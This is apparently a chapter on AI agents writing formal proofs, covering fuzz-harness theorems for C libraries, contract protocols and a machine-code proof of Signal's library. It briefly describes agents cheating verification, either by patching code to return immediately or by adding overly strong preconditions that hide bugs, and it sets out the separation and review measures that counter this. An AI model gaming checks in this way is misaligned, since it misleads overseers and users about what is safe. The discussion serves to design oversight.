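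An agent must also be unable to alter the checks. Strelbytska and colleagues run the proving agent, a reviewing agent and the checking program under three separate user accounts, and only the checking program can add a proof to the main version. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system that freezes specifications after review and lists every assumption its proofs still rely on. When Philipp tested it with deliberate attacks, the verified checkers withstood them, but the tools that enforced the process had six gaps, which he has since fixed. He also notes that a frozen specification can still be wrong.

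Strelbytska and colleagues describe a sound proof of a flawed specification. Their agent had to prove that a protocol for choosing a leader among several computers never produces two leaders in the same term. The agent first claimed that this was false and described ten steps leading to two leaders. The reviewing agent retraced them and found that the first was impossible, because it required one variable to have two different values at once. The proving agent then proved the property. The proof also showed that the protocol as written could never choose a leader in any group of two or more computers.

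## Proving C libraries and modelling their callers

People wrote the public contracts for the libraries that CryptoProver verified. Most C libraries have no formal contracts, and writing a contract for a whole library is harder than writing one for a single function. Any program can call a library's functions in many orders, so a proof about the library depends on a description of what those programs may do. If the description leaves out a legitimate use, the proof doesn't cover that use, and the library may fail there.

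### OSS-Verify: turning a fuzz test into a theorem

OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, gets its description from tests that already exist. Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes open-source projects continuously, using harnesses that the developers maintain. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, a critique of the project, describe how it turns a harness into a proof:

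1. OSS-Verify takes a library and one of its fuzz harnesses. The developers don't have to add anything.
2. A compiler combines the two into a single executable for RISC-V, an open processor design. For C and C++ code it also adds checks that stop the program after an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour.
3. Software combines the executable with Theorem's formal models of RISC-V and of Linux processes, and generates the statement that the program never crashes. Nobody writes any part of this specification by hand.
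4. Claude writes a proof of the statement in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new statement for the patched executable, and Claude proves that instead.

An ordinary C program that reads past the end of a buffer often continues with whatever bytes it finds there, as OpenSSL did with Heartbleed. The added checks stop the program instead, so a proof that it never crashes also rules out the invalid accesses that the checks detect.

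The full theorem is that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without memory-safety violations or failed assertions. This must hold whatever the modelled operating system returns and wherever it places the program's memory. No fuzzer could establish this by trying inputs, because there are about 10²⁴ ten-byte inputs alone, and running them all at a million a second would take 38 billion years.

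The theorem can cover more than crashes if the harness contains assertions. Some harnesses compress the input, decompress the result and assert that it matches the original, so the proof also establishes that decompression always recovers the original input. A harness that only called the faulty Echo would miss the leak, but an assertion that the reply contains only the client's own bytes would fail on Bob's request.

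Step 5 lets the agent change the code, which gives it a way to cheat that CryptoProver's agent did not have. It could make every function return immediately, and the library would never crash. OSS-Verify penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit. The penalties discourage cheating but don't prevent it, so the audit is important. The theorem is also about the patched program, so people using the released version don't get the guarantee until the maintainers adopt the fix.

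### What OSS-Verify proved and found

OSS-Verify proved its theorem for 239 entry points, each with its own harness, in 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*), or about 750,000 per entry point, nearly four times the length of the original seL4 proof. Nobody has to read the proofs, but people do need to check the harnesses, the form of the theorem, and the models of the processor and operating system.

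The attempts uncovered hundreds of bugs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several kinds:

- A counter in decompression code could drop below its minimum, which could lead to a write outside the permitted memory.
- A fault in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.
- An out-of-bounds read depended on the order of operations on file descriptors, the numbers a program uses to refer to open files.
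- The XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
- A logic bug let someone bypass a restriction on loading files.

A fuzzer is unlikely to try inputs as large as the one that triggers the image-decoder bug, but the proof had to account for them. A bug that needed a 70 MB input would exceed the size limit, so the theorem would not cover it. Raising the limit would require generating a new specification and repeating the proof.

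The guarantee has other limits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes it as a bounded property in a modelled environment. The model covers only programs that run in a single thread and are statically linked, meaning they contain all the library code they need. The theorem therefore doesn't cover errors that occur when two threads share data, like the one that sent Alice's message to Bob in the correct Echo. The proofs cover compiled code, so they don't assume that the compiler translated the library correctly. But they don't cover the separately compiled versions for ARM and x86 processors, which most phones and servers use.

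Outsiders can check only some of the work. When Lim and colleagues did their study, 32 of the 123 libraries had public proofs.

### The second read

Lim and colleagues, whose research group at the National University of Singapore has studied fuzzing for a decade, don't dispute the proofs. They argue that a fuzz harness is a poor specification because it is designed to feed random bytes to a library efficiently. A harness typically makes one fixed sequence of calls, so a proof about it covers only that sequence.

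Their example is a small library for reading a stream of bytes. `h_open` creates a handle, a record of the data, its total size (`cap`) and how far the caller has read (`pos`). `h_close` frees the handle. In simplified form, `h_read` works like this:

```
h_read(h, buf, len)
    if h.pos ≥ h.cap: return 0
    if len > h.cap: len := h.cap
    copy len bytes into buf, starting at h.data[h.pos]
    h.pos := h.pos + len
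    return len
```

The bug is in the second check, which should limit `len` to the bytes that remain, `h.cap − h.pos`. Suppose a stream has 64 bytes and a program reads it 40 bytes at a time:

| Call | `pos` before | Bytes remaining | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First read of 40 | 0 | 64 | 40, all valid |
| Second read of 40 | 40 | 24 | 40, of which 16 lie past the end |

The program uses the function correctly, since streams are normally read in chunks. But the fuzz harness opens a handle, reads from it once with a 64-byte buffer, and closes it. On a first read `pos` is 0, so `h.cap` and `h.cap − h.pos` are equal and the faulty check gives the right answer. The proof therefore succeeds for every input up to 64 MB, even though the library has an out-of-bounds read.

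The harness acts as an overly strong precondition, one of the four kinds of incompleteness. It allows only one read per handle, from the beginning. The theorem does not show this restriction, so someone who sees only that the library is "verified" will not know about it. Lim and colleagues worry that this label will create a false sense of assurance.

Their example shows that such a gap is possible, but it is not a bug in one of the 123 libraries and does not show how often such gaps hide real faults. The proofs are still useful for the calls they cover, as the hundreds of bugs show. Anthropic does not claim to have proved the libraries free of bugs. According to РБК-Украина, the company cautions that each guarantee applies only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof.

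### Modelling every legal caller

Calling the functions in random order would cover more uses, but it would also include illegal ones, such as reading from a handle that the program has already closed. The resulting crash is the program's fault, but it would make the theorem false even for a perfect library. A useful harness has to make every legal sequence of calls and no illegal ones.

Lim and colleagues call this a verification harness. It treats the input bytes as a list of instructions, and skips any instruction that would break the library's rules. For the stream library, a simplified version is:

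```
while at least two bytes remain:
    take two bytes, kind and arg
    if kind mod 3 = 0:  close the current handle, if there is one
                        open a new one on the next arg bytes
    if kind mod 3 = 1:  if a handle is open, read (arg mod 64) bytes
    if kind mod 3 = 2:  if a handle is open, close it
close any handle still open
```

The theorem is again that no input makes this program crash, but a 70-byte input now refutes it. The first two bytes, 0 and 64, open a handle on the next 64 bytes. The bytes 1 and 40 then read 40 of those, and a second 1 and 40 read past the end. An agent attempting the proof would need the invariant `h.pos ≤ h.cap`, which the second read breaks.

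The harness restricts the order of the calls but not the contents of the stream. An attacker may control those bytes, so the library has to handle malformed data.

AI agents build these harnesses in four stages. A main agent extracts the rules for using the library from its code and documentation. One sub-agent writes the harness and improves it until tests reach every function and every branch. Another writes the rules about call order as formulas, which then go through spot checks and a language model's review. Finally, the system checks that the harness and the formulas agree, and labels each condition in the harness with the rule it enforces.

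The formulas use linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. G means "always", X means "from the next call on", and A W B means that A holds until B happens, or forever if B never happens. The rules for the stream library are:

```
Reading:  (¬read W open)  ∧  G(close → X(¬read W open))
Opening and closing:  G(open → X(¬open W close))  ∧  (¬close W open)
```

The first formula forbids reads before the first open and between a close and the next open. Lim and colleagues explain the second as meaning that a program never opens a handle twice without closing it in between, and never closes one that isn't open. But the second formula forbids a close only before the first open, so it allows the sequence open, close, close, which would free the same memory twice. The missing part is G(close → X(¬close W open)). The formula still passed the spot checks and the model's review.

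This mistake is harmless here because the harness skips a close when no handle is open. If the harness had made the same mistake, the program would have crashed and the failed proof would have alerted someone. Leaving out a legal call is more dangerous because the proof still succeeds.

The example harness leaves out some legal calls. Because `arg mod 64` is at most 63, the harness never fills the 64-byte buffer, which the original fuzz harness does whenever the stream is long enough. A single byte sets the length of the stream, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. The harness also keeps only one handle open at a time, so it would miss a bug that appears only with two open handles. Lim and colleagues note elsewhere that real programs may have several open. These restrictions are easy to remove, but they show that a proof about a verification harness is not automatically "a proof about every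 well-behaved client", as Lim and colleagues put it.

### Twenty-nine libraries

Lim and colleagues started from the 32 libraries with public proofs and built verification harnesses for 29. They measured what share of each library's functions appears in the old and new harnesses. The table shows a selection:

| Library | Lines of code | Fuzz harness | Verification harness | Ordering rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
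| cgif (GIF images) | 1,760 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 2 |
| cJSON (data format) | 4,002 | 6.5% | 100.0% | 5 |
| zlib (compression) | 17,445 | 58.0% | 93.2% | 6 |
| libpcap (network capture) | 46,453 | 9.4% | 88.7% | 4 |
| zstd (compression) | 50,891 | 30.3% | 90.4% | 13 |
| Varnish (web cache) | 120,139 | 0.7% | 71.7% | 20 |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% | 8.1 |

For 15 of the 29 libraries, the fuzz harness used less than a tenth of the functions. This is strong evidence that "verified library" misleadingly describes what OSS-Verify proved. Some of the remaining gaps in the new harnesses involve functions that exist only in other configurations of a library, start other processes or use the file system.

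The measure counts a function as covered if the harness calls it at all, so a harness that called every function once in a fixed order would score 100%. The fuzz harness for cgif has full coverage by this measure and could still miss a bug like the one in `h_read`.

Lim and colleagues left out the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 functions, and they thought a harness for so many would be too large for anyone to review properly. The method therefore does not yet cover OpenSSL, the library in which Heartbleed occurred. They also left out a third project because it was an application, which has no callers to model. They compared the harnesses for the other 29 libraries with the documentation and didn't have to rewrite any.

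The study contains no proofs about these harnesses. Lim and colleagues released them as challenges for others and expect the proofs to be much harder. A fuzz harness makes a short, fixed series of calls starting from a freshly initialised library, whereas a verification harness allows any number of calls, each of which can depend on all the earlier ones. The prover needs an invariant that describes every state a legal caller could produce, plus a lemma for each function showing that it preserves the invariant. In real libraries these invariants involve linked structures in memory and buffers that pass between caller and library, and the agent must state them about machine code.

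The harnesses are already useful for ordinary fuzzing. Lim and colleagues report finding new bugs when they ran the libraries with the harnesses, but they don't say how many.

### Contracts that work together

*Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Accord, a system that has proved theorems about legal callers. Accord works on C source code and gives each function its own contract, so it doesn't have to prove everything about a long sequence of calls at once. Its proofs use VST, a set of Rocq tools for reasoning about C.

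Li and colleagues use a linked list to show that a contract for each function is not enough. The function `list_length` stores its count in an integer that can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and counting one more item would cause an overflow, which is undefined behaviour in C. A first contract might place no limit on the list's length, but then the proof can't get past the line that adds one to the counter. Adding a precondition that the list has at most 2,147,483,647 items solves this problem.

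Suppose a program creates a list, adds 1, adds 2, removes 1 and then calls `list_length`, which requires that the list isn't too long. If the contract for `list_push`, which adds an item, guarantees only that there is still a valid list afterwards, the proof of `list_push` succeeds. But that postcondition is too weak to establish how long the list is, so no proof can show that the program is allowed to call `list_length`.

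The revised contracts state exactly what the list contains after each call. Accord collects such rules into an interface protocol, which lists the calls a program may make in each situation and what it holds afterwards. A simplified protocol for the list would be:

| Call | Allowed when the program has | Afterwards it has |
|---|---|---|
| `list_new` | No list | An empty list |
| `list_push(v)` | A list *xs* | *v* followed by *xs* |
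| `list_remove(v)` | A list *xs* | *xs* without its first *v*, if there is one |
| `list_length` | A list *xs* of at most 2,147,483,647 items | *xs*, unchanged |
| `list_free` | A list *xs* | No list |

The example program now has lists of 0, 1, 2 and 1 items in turn, so its call to `list_length` is legal.

Accord builds contracts and proofs in two phases. In the first, it writes contracts in English, starting from the library's requirements and working down to the functions that others depend on, so that each contract guarantees what the function's callers need. It then writes the formal versions from the bottom up and drafts the protocol. In the second phase, it tries to prove that each function meets its contract and that the contracts support the protocol. If a proof attempt fails, Accord can revise the contracts or the protocol, as with the limit on the length of the list.

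Rocq checks the proofs. A general theorem guarantees that, if the functions meet their contracts, a program that follows the protocol will cause no runtime errors inside the library. The proofs don't establish that the protocol matches the library's intended use, so a person has to check whether a precondition is too strong or the protocol omits a sequence of calls that should be legal.

Li and colleagues tested Accord on seven cases, including three parts of openHiTLS, an industrial cryptographic library. It proved memory safety for all 259 functions they selected. It also proved functional correctness for a red-black tree, a structure for keeping data sorted, and for openHiTLS's version of ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme. The team estimates that human review took between ten minutes and eight hours per case. Unlike OSS-Verify's proofs, Accord's are about C source code, so they rely on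 a formal model of C and on the code's translation into that model. Some also depend on axioms and on assumptions about outside functions, which Accord lists for the reviewer.

The review revealed a bug that the proofs had not. For SLH-DSA, another signature scheme in openHiTLS, Accord had written a contract that restricted the order of calls. When the researchers examined this restriction, they found an out-of-bounds read, which the library's developers have since fixed.

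### Who decides what a caller may do

A project to verify liblzma, a compression library written in C, controls such restrictions more tightly. Agents write the proofs, but people must approve every change to a contract. The project has produced 22 proofs and uncovered undefined behaviour in the library.

| Project | Who describes the legal callers | Human check on the description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
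| OSS-Verify | Developers, through harnesses they wrote for fuzzing | None specific to the proof | 239 entry points proved |
| Pre-QED | Agents, from code and documentation | Light review of the finished harness | 29 harnesses, not yet proved |
| Accord | Agents, who revise the rules during the proof | Review of the contracts and protocol, up to eight hours per case | 259 functions proved |
| liblzma | Agents and people, through the contracts | Approval of every change | 22 proofs |

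The results column can't be used to rank the projects, because an entry point can involve thousands of lines of code while a function may have only ten. It is more useful to compare how each approach would handle the bug in `h_read`.

An agent that tries to prove `h_read` safe will get stuck, because nothing guarantees that `pos + len` stays within the stream. The easiest way to finish is to add the precondition `pos = 0`, which limits callers to one read and lets every remaining proof succeed. In OSS-Verify, the fuzz harness reads only once, which already has the same effect as this precondition, so the agent never encounters the problem.

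Pre-QED's agents write their rules before anyone attempts a proof, so they have no stuck proof to work around. But they read the code and could mistake its limitations for rules. If the documentation mentions reading in chunks, they will probably allow it. Without documentation, they might reasonably decide either way.

Accord is more exposed to this error because it revises contracts in response to failed proofs. It relies on the final review to catch the error, which worked for SLH-DSA, but that reviewer had to notice one suspicious condition among all the contracts in the library. Under liblzma's rule, a person would see the request to add `pos = 0` by itself, while the agent still had the failed proof that prompted it. It would then be much easier to ask whether programs are supposed to be able to read in chunks.

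Having a person approve every contract change is probably the best protection against an agent that excuses a bug by blaming the caller. But it takes more human attention, which would be hard to supply for 123 libraries. It also won't reveal that the first contract already forbids a legitimate use, because there is no change to approve.

Combining these approaches seems sensible. Agents could draft the callers' rules from the documentation, as in Pre-QED, before they see a failed proof. People could approve those rules once and then review only requests to tighten them. Fuzzing the library with the draft harness would expose shallow bugs before anyone attempted a proof.

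These rules all apply to the programmer who uses the library, and they guarantee nothing about a program that ignores them. An application that closes a handle twice can corrupt its own memory even if every function in the library has a proof, so a guarantee for the application's users requires a proof about the application too.

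## Proving a messaging protocol down to machine code

The Signal messaging app gets its encryption from a library called libsignal. Proving the library's functions separately is not enough for Signal's users, because their safety also depends on the other person's device and on a network and server that an attacker may control. They need guarantees about the protocol, the rules that determine which messages the devices exchange and which keys protect them. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof that extends such guarantees down to libsignal's machine instructions.

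### Correct functions in an insecure protocol

Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob for the first time while his phone is off. Bob's phone has already uploaded several public keys to Signal's server: a long-term identity key, a "signed prekey" that it signs with the identity key and replaces from time to time, and a supply of one-time prekeys. Alice's phone downloads one of each, checks the signature and generates a new key pair.

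The phones then use Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Each phone combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same secret. Nobody can work out this secret from the public keys alone. Alice's phone computes four such secrets and mixes them into one initial key.

Suppose an attacker controls the server, and Alice's app has a bug and never calls the function that checks the signature. The attacker sends Bob's real identity key to Alice, along with forged prekeys whose private keys the attacker knows.

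| Alice's key | Bob's key | Can the attacker compute the secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Signed prekey | Yes, the prekey is forged |
| Fresh key | Identity key | No |
| Fresh key | Signed prekey | Yes, the prekey is forged |
| Fresh key | One-time prekey | Yes, the prekey is forged |

The attacker can't read Alice's message yet but can keep a copy. If the attacker steals Bob's identity key a year later, they can compute the missing secret and read the message. If Alice's phone had checked the signature, the same theft would have revealed nothing, because Bob's phone would have deleted its private prekeys by then.

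Every function in this app can meet its contract even though the app accepts forged prekeys. The signature-checking function would reject them, but the app never calls it. Signal's current handshake, PQXDH, adds a fifth secret from a post-quantum algorithm, which is designed to resist quantum computers. This doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can forge the post-quantum prekey too.

### Claims about an attacker

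A protocol theorem has to list what the attacker can do. Said and Morio (2026), in *From Specs to Apps*, model Signal in Tamarin, the prover that Cremers and colleagues used for Wi-Fi. Their attacker can drop, inject and replay any message, steal any user's identity key and prekeys, and break Diffie-Hellman, as a large quantum computer could. Against attackers like this, a messaging protocol should have four properties:

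| Property | Claim |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | The attacker never learns a key that two honest devices share |
| Authentication | If Bob's device completes a handshake with Alice, hers began a matching one with the same keys |
| Forward secrecy | Stealing keys today doesn't reveal earlier messages |
| Post-compromise security | After a theft, new messages become secret again once the devices have exchanged fresh keys |

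None of these holds without exceptions, so the exact theorem lists them. In simplified form, Said and Morio's theorem about the initial key on Bob's side is:

```
If    Bob finishes a handshake at time i with key k,
      and the attacker ever learns k,
then  the attacker stole Alice's or Bob's identity key before i
  or  stole Bob's signed prekey before i
  or  stole both of Bob's one-time keys, ordinary and post-quantum
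  or  broke Diffie-Hellman before i
  or  broke Diffie-Hellman after i and stole Bob's post-quantum key
```

Stealing an identity key after time *i* is not on the list, so it can't expose the session key. This is forward secrecy for the handshake. The last line describes an attacker who records traffic now and gets a quantum computer later. That attacker would still need Bob's post-quantum key.

Each extra exception weakens the theorem, as does each power the attacker lacks. If the attacker could never steal a key, a protocol that used one key forever could be proved forward secret. Only someone who read the list of the attacker's powers would see the weakness.

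The authentication theorem has a similar exception for an attacker who has already broken Diffie-Hellman. Said and Morio note that it therefore gives no protection against a quantum attacker who actively impersonates someone. "Post-quantum" in PQXDH refers to the secrecy of recorded messages.

### How a conversation recovers

After the handshake, the Double Ratchet keeps changing the keys. For each message, a one-way function turns the current chain key into a message key and the next chain key, and the phone deletes the old keys. From time to time the phones also exchange new Diffie-Hellman keys and mix the result into a root key, which produces new chains.

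Suppose an attacker copies all the session keys on Alice's phone at noon and afterwards only listens:

1. Messages from before noon stay secret, because the one-way function can't run backwards.
2. The attacker can read Alice's next messages by running the function forwards.
3. Bob replies with a new public key. The attacker combines it with Alice's stolen private key and reads the reply.
4. Alice's phone generates a new private key for her answer. The attacker knows neither her new key nor Bob's, so the answer is secret.

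In October 2025, Signal added a third ratchet, SPQR, which provides forward secrecy and post-compromise security against quantum computers. Signal mixes SPQR's output with the Double Ratchet's, and the combination is called the Triple Ratchet.

Recovery at step 4 applies to one session, meaning one handshake and the keys that follow from it. Signal and WhatsApp allow several sessions between the same two devices, so an attacker who has stolen Alice's identity key can start another session in her name even after the first one has recovered. Said and Morio used Tamarin to test whether the entire conversation recovers, and it found the expected counterexample for both apps. "Recovers after a compromise" therefore doesn't cover everything Bob receives under Alice's name.

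### AlphaProof Code

Proofs about protocols usually stop at a model of the design. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced AlphaProof Code, a system whose proofs extend to the compiled library. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proofs cover libsignal built for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. For the PQXDH handshake and the Triple Ratchet, the theorems address confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises.

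Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the work in stages:

1. People chose the scope and prepared instructions for agents with different jobs, such as writing specifications, proving and coordinating.
2. Agents running on Gemini 4 Carbon wrote a Lean model of the machine: what each instruction does, how registers, memory and system calls work, and how a Linux process behaves.
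3. Researchers and several models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol itself.
5. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to prove that libsignal's instructions do what the specifications require.
6. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of the code for people to check.

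One of the two large proofs shows that the model of the protocol allows everything the binary can do, and the other shows that nothing the model allows breaks the security properties. Together they show that the binary can't break those properties either. Because the first proof is about the binary's machine instructions, nobody has to trust the Rust compiler.

That argument can fail when a property compares two runs, as Echo's confidentiality property did. If a protocol model lets a padding byte have any value, a binary that always puts a byte of the secret key there conforms to the model but leaks that byte. The link between the layers must therefore precisely constrain every output that could carry a secret, which is one reason such proofs are harder than proofs that a program never crashes.

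The total is about 6.5 million lines, although the summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives "over three million". According to Libnanews, the result relies on some 26,000 lines that people must trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the machine. That is 0.4% of the total, but it would still fill 520 pages at 50 lines a page. A mistake in these lines can invalidate the conclusion even if every proof checks. For example, when an AArch64 instruction writes to the lower half of a 64-bit register, the processor clears the upper half. If the Lean model left the upper half unchanged, the agents' theorems would not describe a real processor.

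DeepMind says the work took four weeks. That is calendar time for a team working with many agents, so it isn't directly comparable to the 20 person-years spent on seL4's proof. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that Google declined to reveal the cost. The researchers also acknowledged a head start from earlier proofs about smaller parts of Signal's code.

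### Where the effort went

The technical paper, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, reports that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". For seL4, proofs took more effort than specifications. If agents keep reducing the effort that proofs take, people should spend an even larger share of their time on specifications.

The paper also calls writing specifications against real code "a stress test for the literature". Cryspen's earlier *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* describes a specification gap that its researchers found while trying to prove the handshake secure. Bob signs an ordinary prekey and a post-quantum prekey with the same identity key. His phone encodes each key as a string of bytes before signing it, but the written specification was imprecise about how. If an ordinary key and a post-quantum key had the same encoding, an attacker could present one as the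 other and the signature would still be valid.

The researchers could finish the proof only by assuming that the two encodings never coincide:

EncodeEC(*x*) ≠ EncodeKEM(*y*) for all keys *x* and *y*

Putting a different first byte in front of each type of key ensures this. The condition is easy to overlook, but the proof couldn't proceed without it. A failed proof would not have revealed the properties that the researchers left out. Cryspen lists two: protection against replayed messages and deniability (being able to deny having sent a message).

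Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which would be like letting it set its own exams, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. AlphaProof Code follows this principle only in part, since models helped draft the specifications. The experts' review is the safeguard, though they would probably recognise a wrong formula more easily than a missing one.

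### Two old bugs

DeepMind's analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of the protocol it covered. That result is hard to interpret alone, because an analysis with a weak specification would also find none. The researchers therefore put two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into an isolated copy of the code.

*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Wired's account that the system identified the flaws and showed that the old versions "could not be formally verified". ETV Bharat describes a machine-checked proof that each faulty version was insecure. That is a stronger result, because a prover can fail to find a proof even when a protocol is secure.

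Such a proof also shows that the theorem isn't empty. A security theorem has the form "every run that meets these conditions is secure". To refute it for the faulty code, the system must show that at least one run meets the conditions and is insecure, which it couldn't do if the conditions were impossible to meet, like Houdini's contradictory preconditions. Contradictory axioms are a separate danger, because they would let the system prove anything, including this refutation. Said and Morio also guard against empty theorems by proving 12 "sanity traces" for each model, which confirm that every step of the protocol can happen.

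The test provides much less evidence about completeness. The two bugs work like mutants, and the specification excluded both. But a specification that excluded only 70% of bugs would still exclude two randomly chosen ones about half the time. The researchers also picked these two bugs rather than choosing them at random, and if they knew about the bugs when they wrote the specifications, they would probably have included the properties that the bugs break. No bug of this kind can show that a property is missing altogether, because the system can prove code insecure only against a stated property.

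A better test would freeze the specifications and then check them against every vulnerability that Signal has fixed in the code they cover, including those that come to light later. DeepMind has said it will release the specification and the proof, so outsiders could run this test.

### What the theorem assumes

According to Libnanews, contracts and assumptions stand in for the low-level cryptographic components. Some of these are claims about code, such as that a function multiplies a curve point correctly. People and agents have used Verus to prove such claims about the Rust source of curve25519-dalek. To use those proofs to support a Lean theorem about machine code, someone would have to show that the Verus and Lean contracts agree and that the compiler preserved the behaviour.

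Other assumptions are mathematical, such as that nobody can break Diffie-Hellman efficiently. No one has proved such assumptions for any practical cryptosystem, so even a perfect proof of libsignal would depend on them.

The proof also leaves out most of what a user touches. It covers an AArch64 Linux build of the library, not the whole Signal app, and an iPhone runs different instructions from the ones in the theorem. Spyware that reads the screen can get messages without attacking the protocol. And as Tom's Hardware points out, a proof about libsignal probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy users' messages. Echo's public log was the same kind of gap, with far less at stake.

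News outlets extended the result to WhatsApp in their headlines. ETV Bharat, for example, credited the system with proving that WhatsApp's encryption works. WhatsApp builds on the Signal protocol, but Said and Morio found that WhatsApp Web uses a modified version of libsignal. The November 2025 version they studied also used an older handshake without the post-quantum part. The proof is about the instructions in Signal's own library, so it can't transfer to different code. At most, it gives more reason to trust the parts of the design that WhatsApp and Signal share.

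### Proofs that have to last

Signal Shot, the project behind some of the earlier proofs, is a joint effort of Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. It began on 20 April 2026. Lean FRO (2026) describes the project's aim as verifying the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. Infobae reports that the project also aims to verify the complete app, which would go well beyond DeepMind's result.

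Signal Shot works on the source code. Aeneas translates Rust into Lean, where people and agents prove theorems about the translation using two shared libraries, Mathlib for mathematics and CSLib for computer science. Kohli and Chaudhuri both sit on CSLib's steering committee, so DeepMind's work is independent of Signal but has some ties to the people around Signal Shot.

The plan that the Beneficial AI Foundation has published starts with abstract models of the protocols and their attackers. Braga, in *PQXDH in Lean*, has formalised the handshake at this level. Tamarin treats encryption as unbreakable unless a rule says otherwise, but Braga's version defines security through games, as cryptographers usually do. In the basic game, the attacker receives two public keys and a value, which is either their Diffie-Hellman secret or random. The attacker's advantage is

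|Pr[attacker answers "real" when it is real] − Pr[attacker answers "real" when it is random]|

An attacker who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0. A security proof shows that anyone who could break the protocol with noticeable probability could also gain a noticeable advantage in a game like this one. The assumption that nobody can gain such an advantage is then a single explicit line in the theorem.

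DeepMind's proof covers the machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, as a proof of the source code would. But a source code proof is easier to maintain. A compiler update can change thousands of instructions without changing a line of Rust, and DeepMind's 5.3 million lines of proof are about particular instructions. Agents may be able to repair or regenerate those lines cheaply, but DeepMind hasn't published figures on the cost, so nobody can tell whether Signal could repeat the proof for each release.

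On a smaller scale, Signal's engineers maintain and extend proofs about the core of the SPQR ratchet as part of their normal work. Cryspen, a verified-cryptography company, made the proofs with hax, a tool that translates Rust for provers, and describes them in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*. The proofs run automatically whenever someone changes the code. Developers get a warning if a change breaks an invariant and might make the program panic (Rust's term for stopping abruptly on an error).

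Freedom from panics is a much weaker property than secrecy, but it matters in a messaging app because an attacker who could trigger a panic with a malformed message could keep crashing someone's phone. The proofs cover only a small part of the library, and Cryspen considered verification of the full codebase "still some distance away". Even so, a modest proof that runs on every change could be more useful to next year's users than a deep proof about a version they no longer have, though it would be best to have both.

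Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, at the source-code level. Its engineers are rewriting algorithms in Rust and using Aeneas to prove the new code in Lean. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) uses the same tools. Such work addresses the layer that AlphaProof Code covers with contracts, so the projects could eventually support one another if their specifications match.

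### Checking a model against the running app

Said and Morio checked an app against the model while it ran, rather than proving that it follows the model in every run. Their tool, SpecMon, reads the same rules as Tamarin. They modified Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web to report each network message and each cryptographic call, with its inputs and result, and SpecMon checked whether a rule allowed each one.

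For example, one rule might let an app that holds a certain chain key derive a message key from it, and another might let the app encrypt with that message key. If the app encrypts with a key that no earlier step produced, no rule fits and SpecMon reports a violation. The cause can be a fault in the app or a gap in the model. In one case, SpecMon rejected a normal Signal Desktop conversation because the model, adapted from earlier research, left out the Diffie-Hellman ratchet step that Signal Desktop performs before its first message. Said and Morio added the step to the model.

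After these corrections, SpecMon accepted all the recorded traffic, including a Signal session with 995 sending or receiving events. On a laptop, Tamarin proved or rechecked the authentication and secrecy theorems and reproduced the counterexample about whole conversations in 53 seconds for Signal and 77 for WhatsApp. The sanity traces took another six minutes for Signal and four for WhatsApp. The WhatsApp work took three person-weeks, even though the app's source code isn't public and no formal model of it existed.

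Said and Morio also put faults in deliberately:

| Fault | Detected? |
|---|---|
| Send a secret key in an extra message | Yes, no rule allows the message |
| Add the key to a protocol message as a new field | Yes, the format doesn't match |
| Put the key in the text of a chat message | No |
| Use a ratchet step without generating a fresh key | Yes, the generation step is missing |
| Skip the signature check on Bob's prekeys | Yes, the check is missing |

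The last fault would let a dishonest server forge prekeys. Checking each function against its own contract would miss it, but here one run is enough to expose it.

The method is weaker than a proof because it covers only observed runs. The tests left out group messages, and a fault on a path they never reached would go unnoticed. The method also requires trusting the code that reports the events. Tamarin verifies a simplified version of the model that SpecMon checks, and Said and Morio justify the simplifications only informally.

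SpecMon can examine apps that DeepMind's method hasn't been applied to, and it showed how WhatsApp Web behaves in practice. Signal sends read receipts through the ratchet, so reading a message can trigger a key change. WhatsApp Web handles them outside the ratchet and therefore changes keys less often, so a Signal conversation may recover sooner after keys are stolen. Said and Morio found no attack based on this difference, and they don't conclude that WhatsApp is less secure, since recovery also depends on how long old keys stay in memory, which SpecMon can't observe. A proof that the protocol eventually recovers wouldn't distinguish between the two apps, because it doesn't cover how soon recovery happens.

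The approach could not have detected the key in the text of a chat message, because the rules let a user send any text and nothing distinguishes an encoded key from an ordinary message. A proof of libsignal would also miss this fault, because the library would correctly encrypt whatever text the app supplied. Said and Morio suggest keeping the keys behind an interface that uses them for the app without revealing them. That would protect the keys from a dishonest app, but the app would still need to see the messages to display them.

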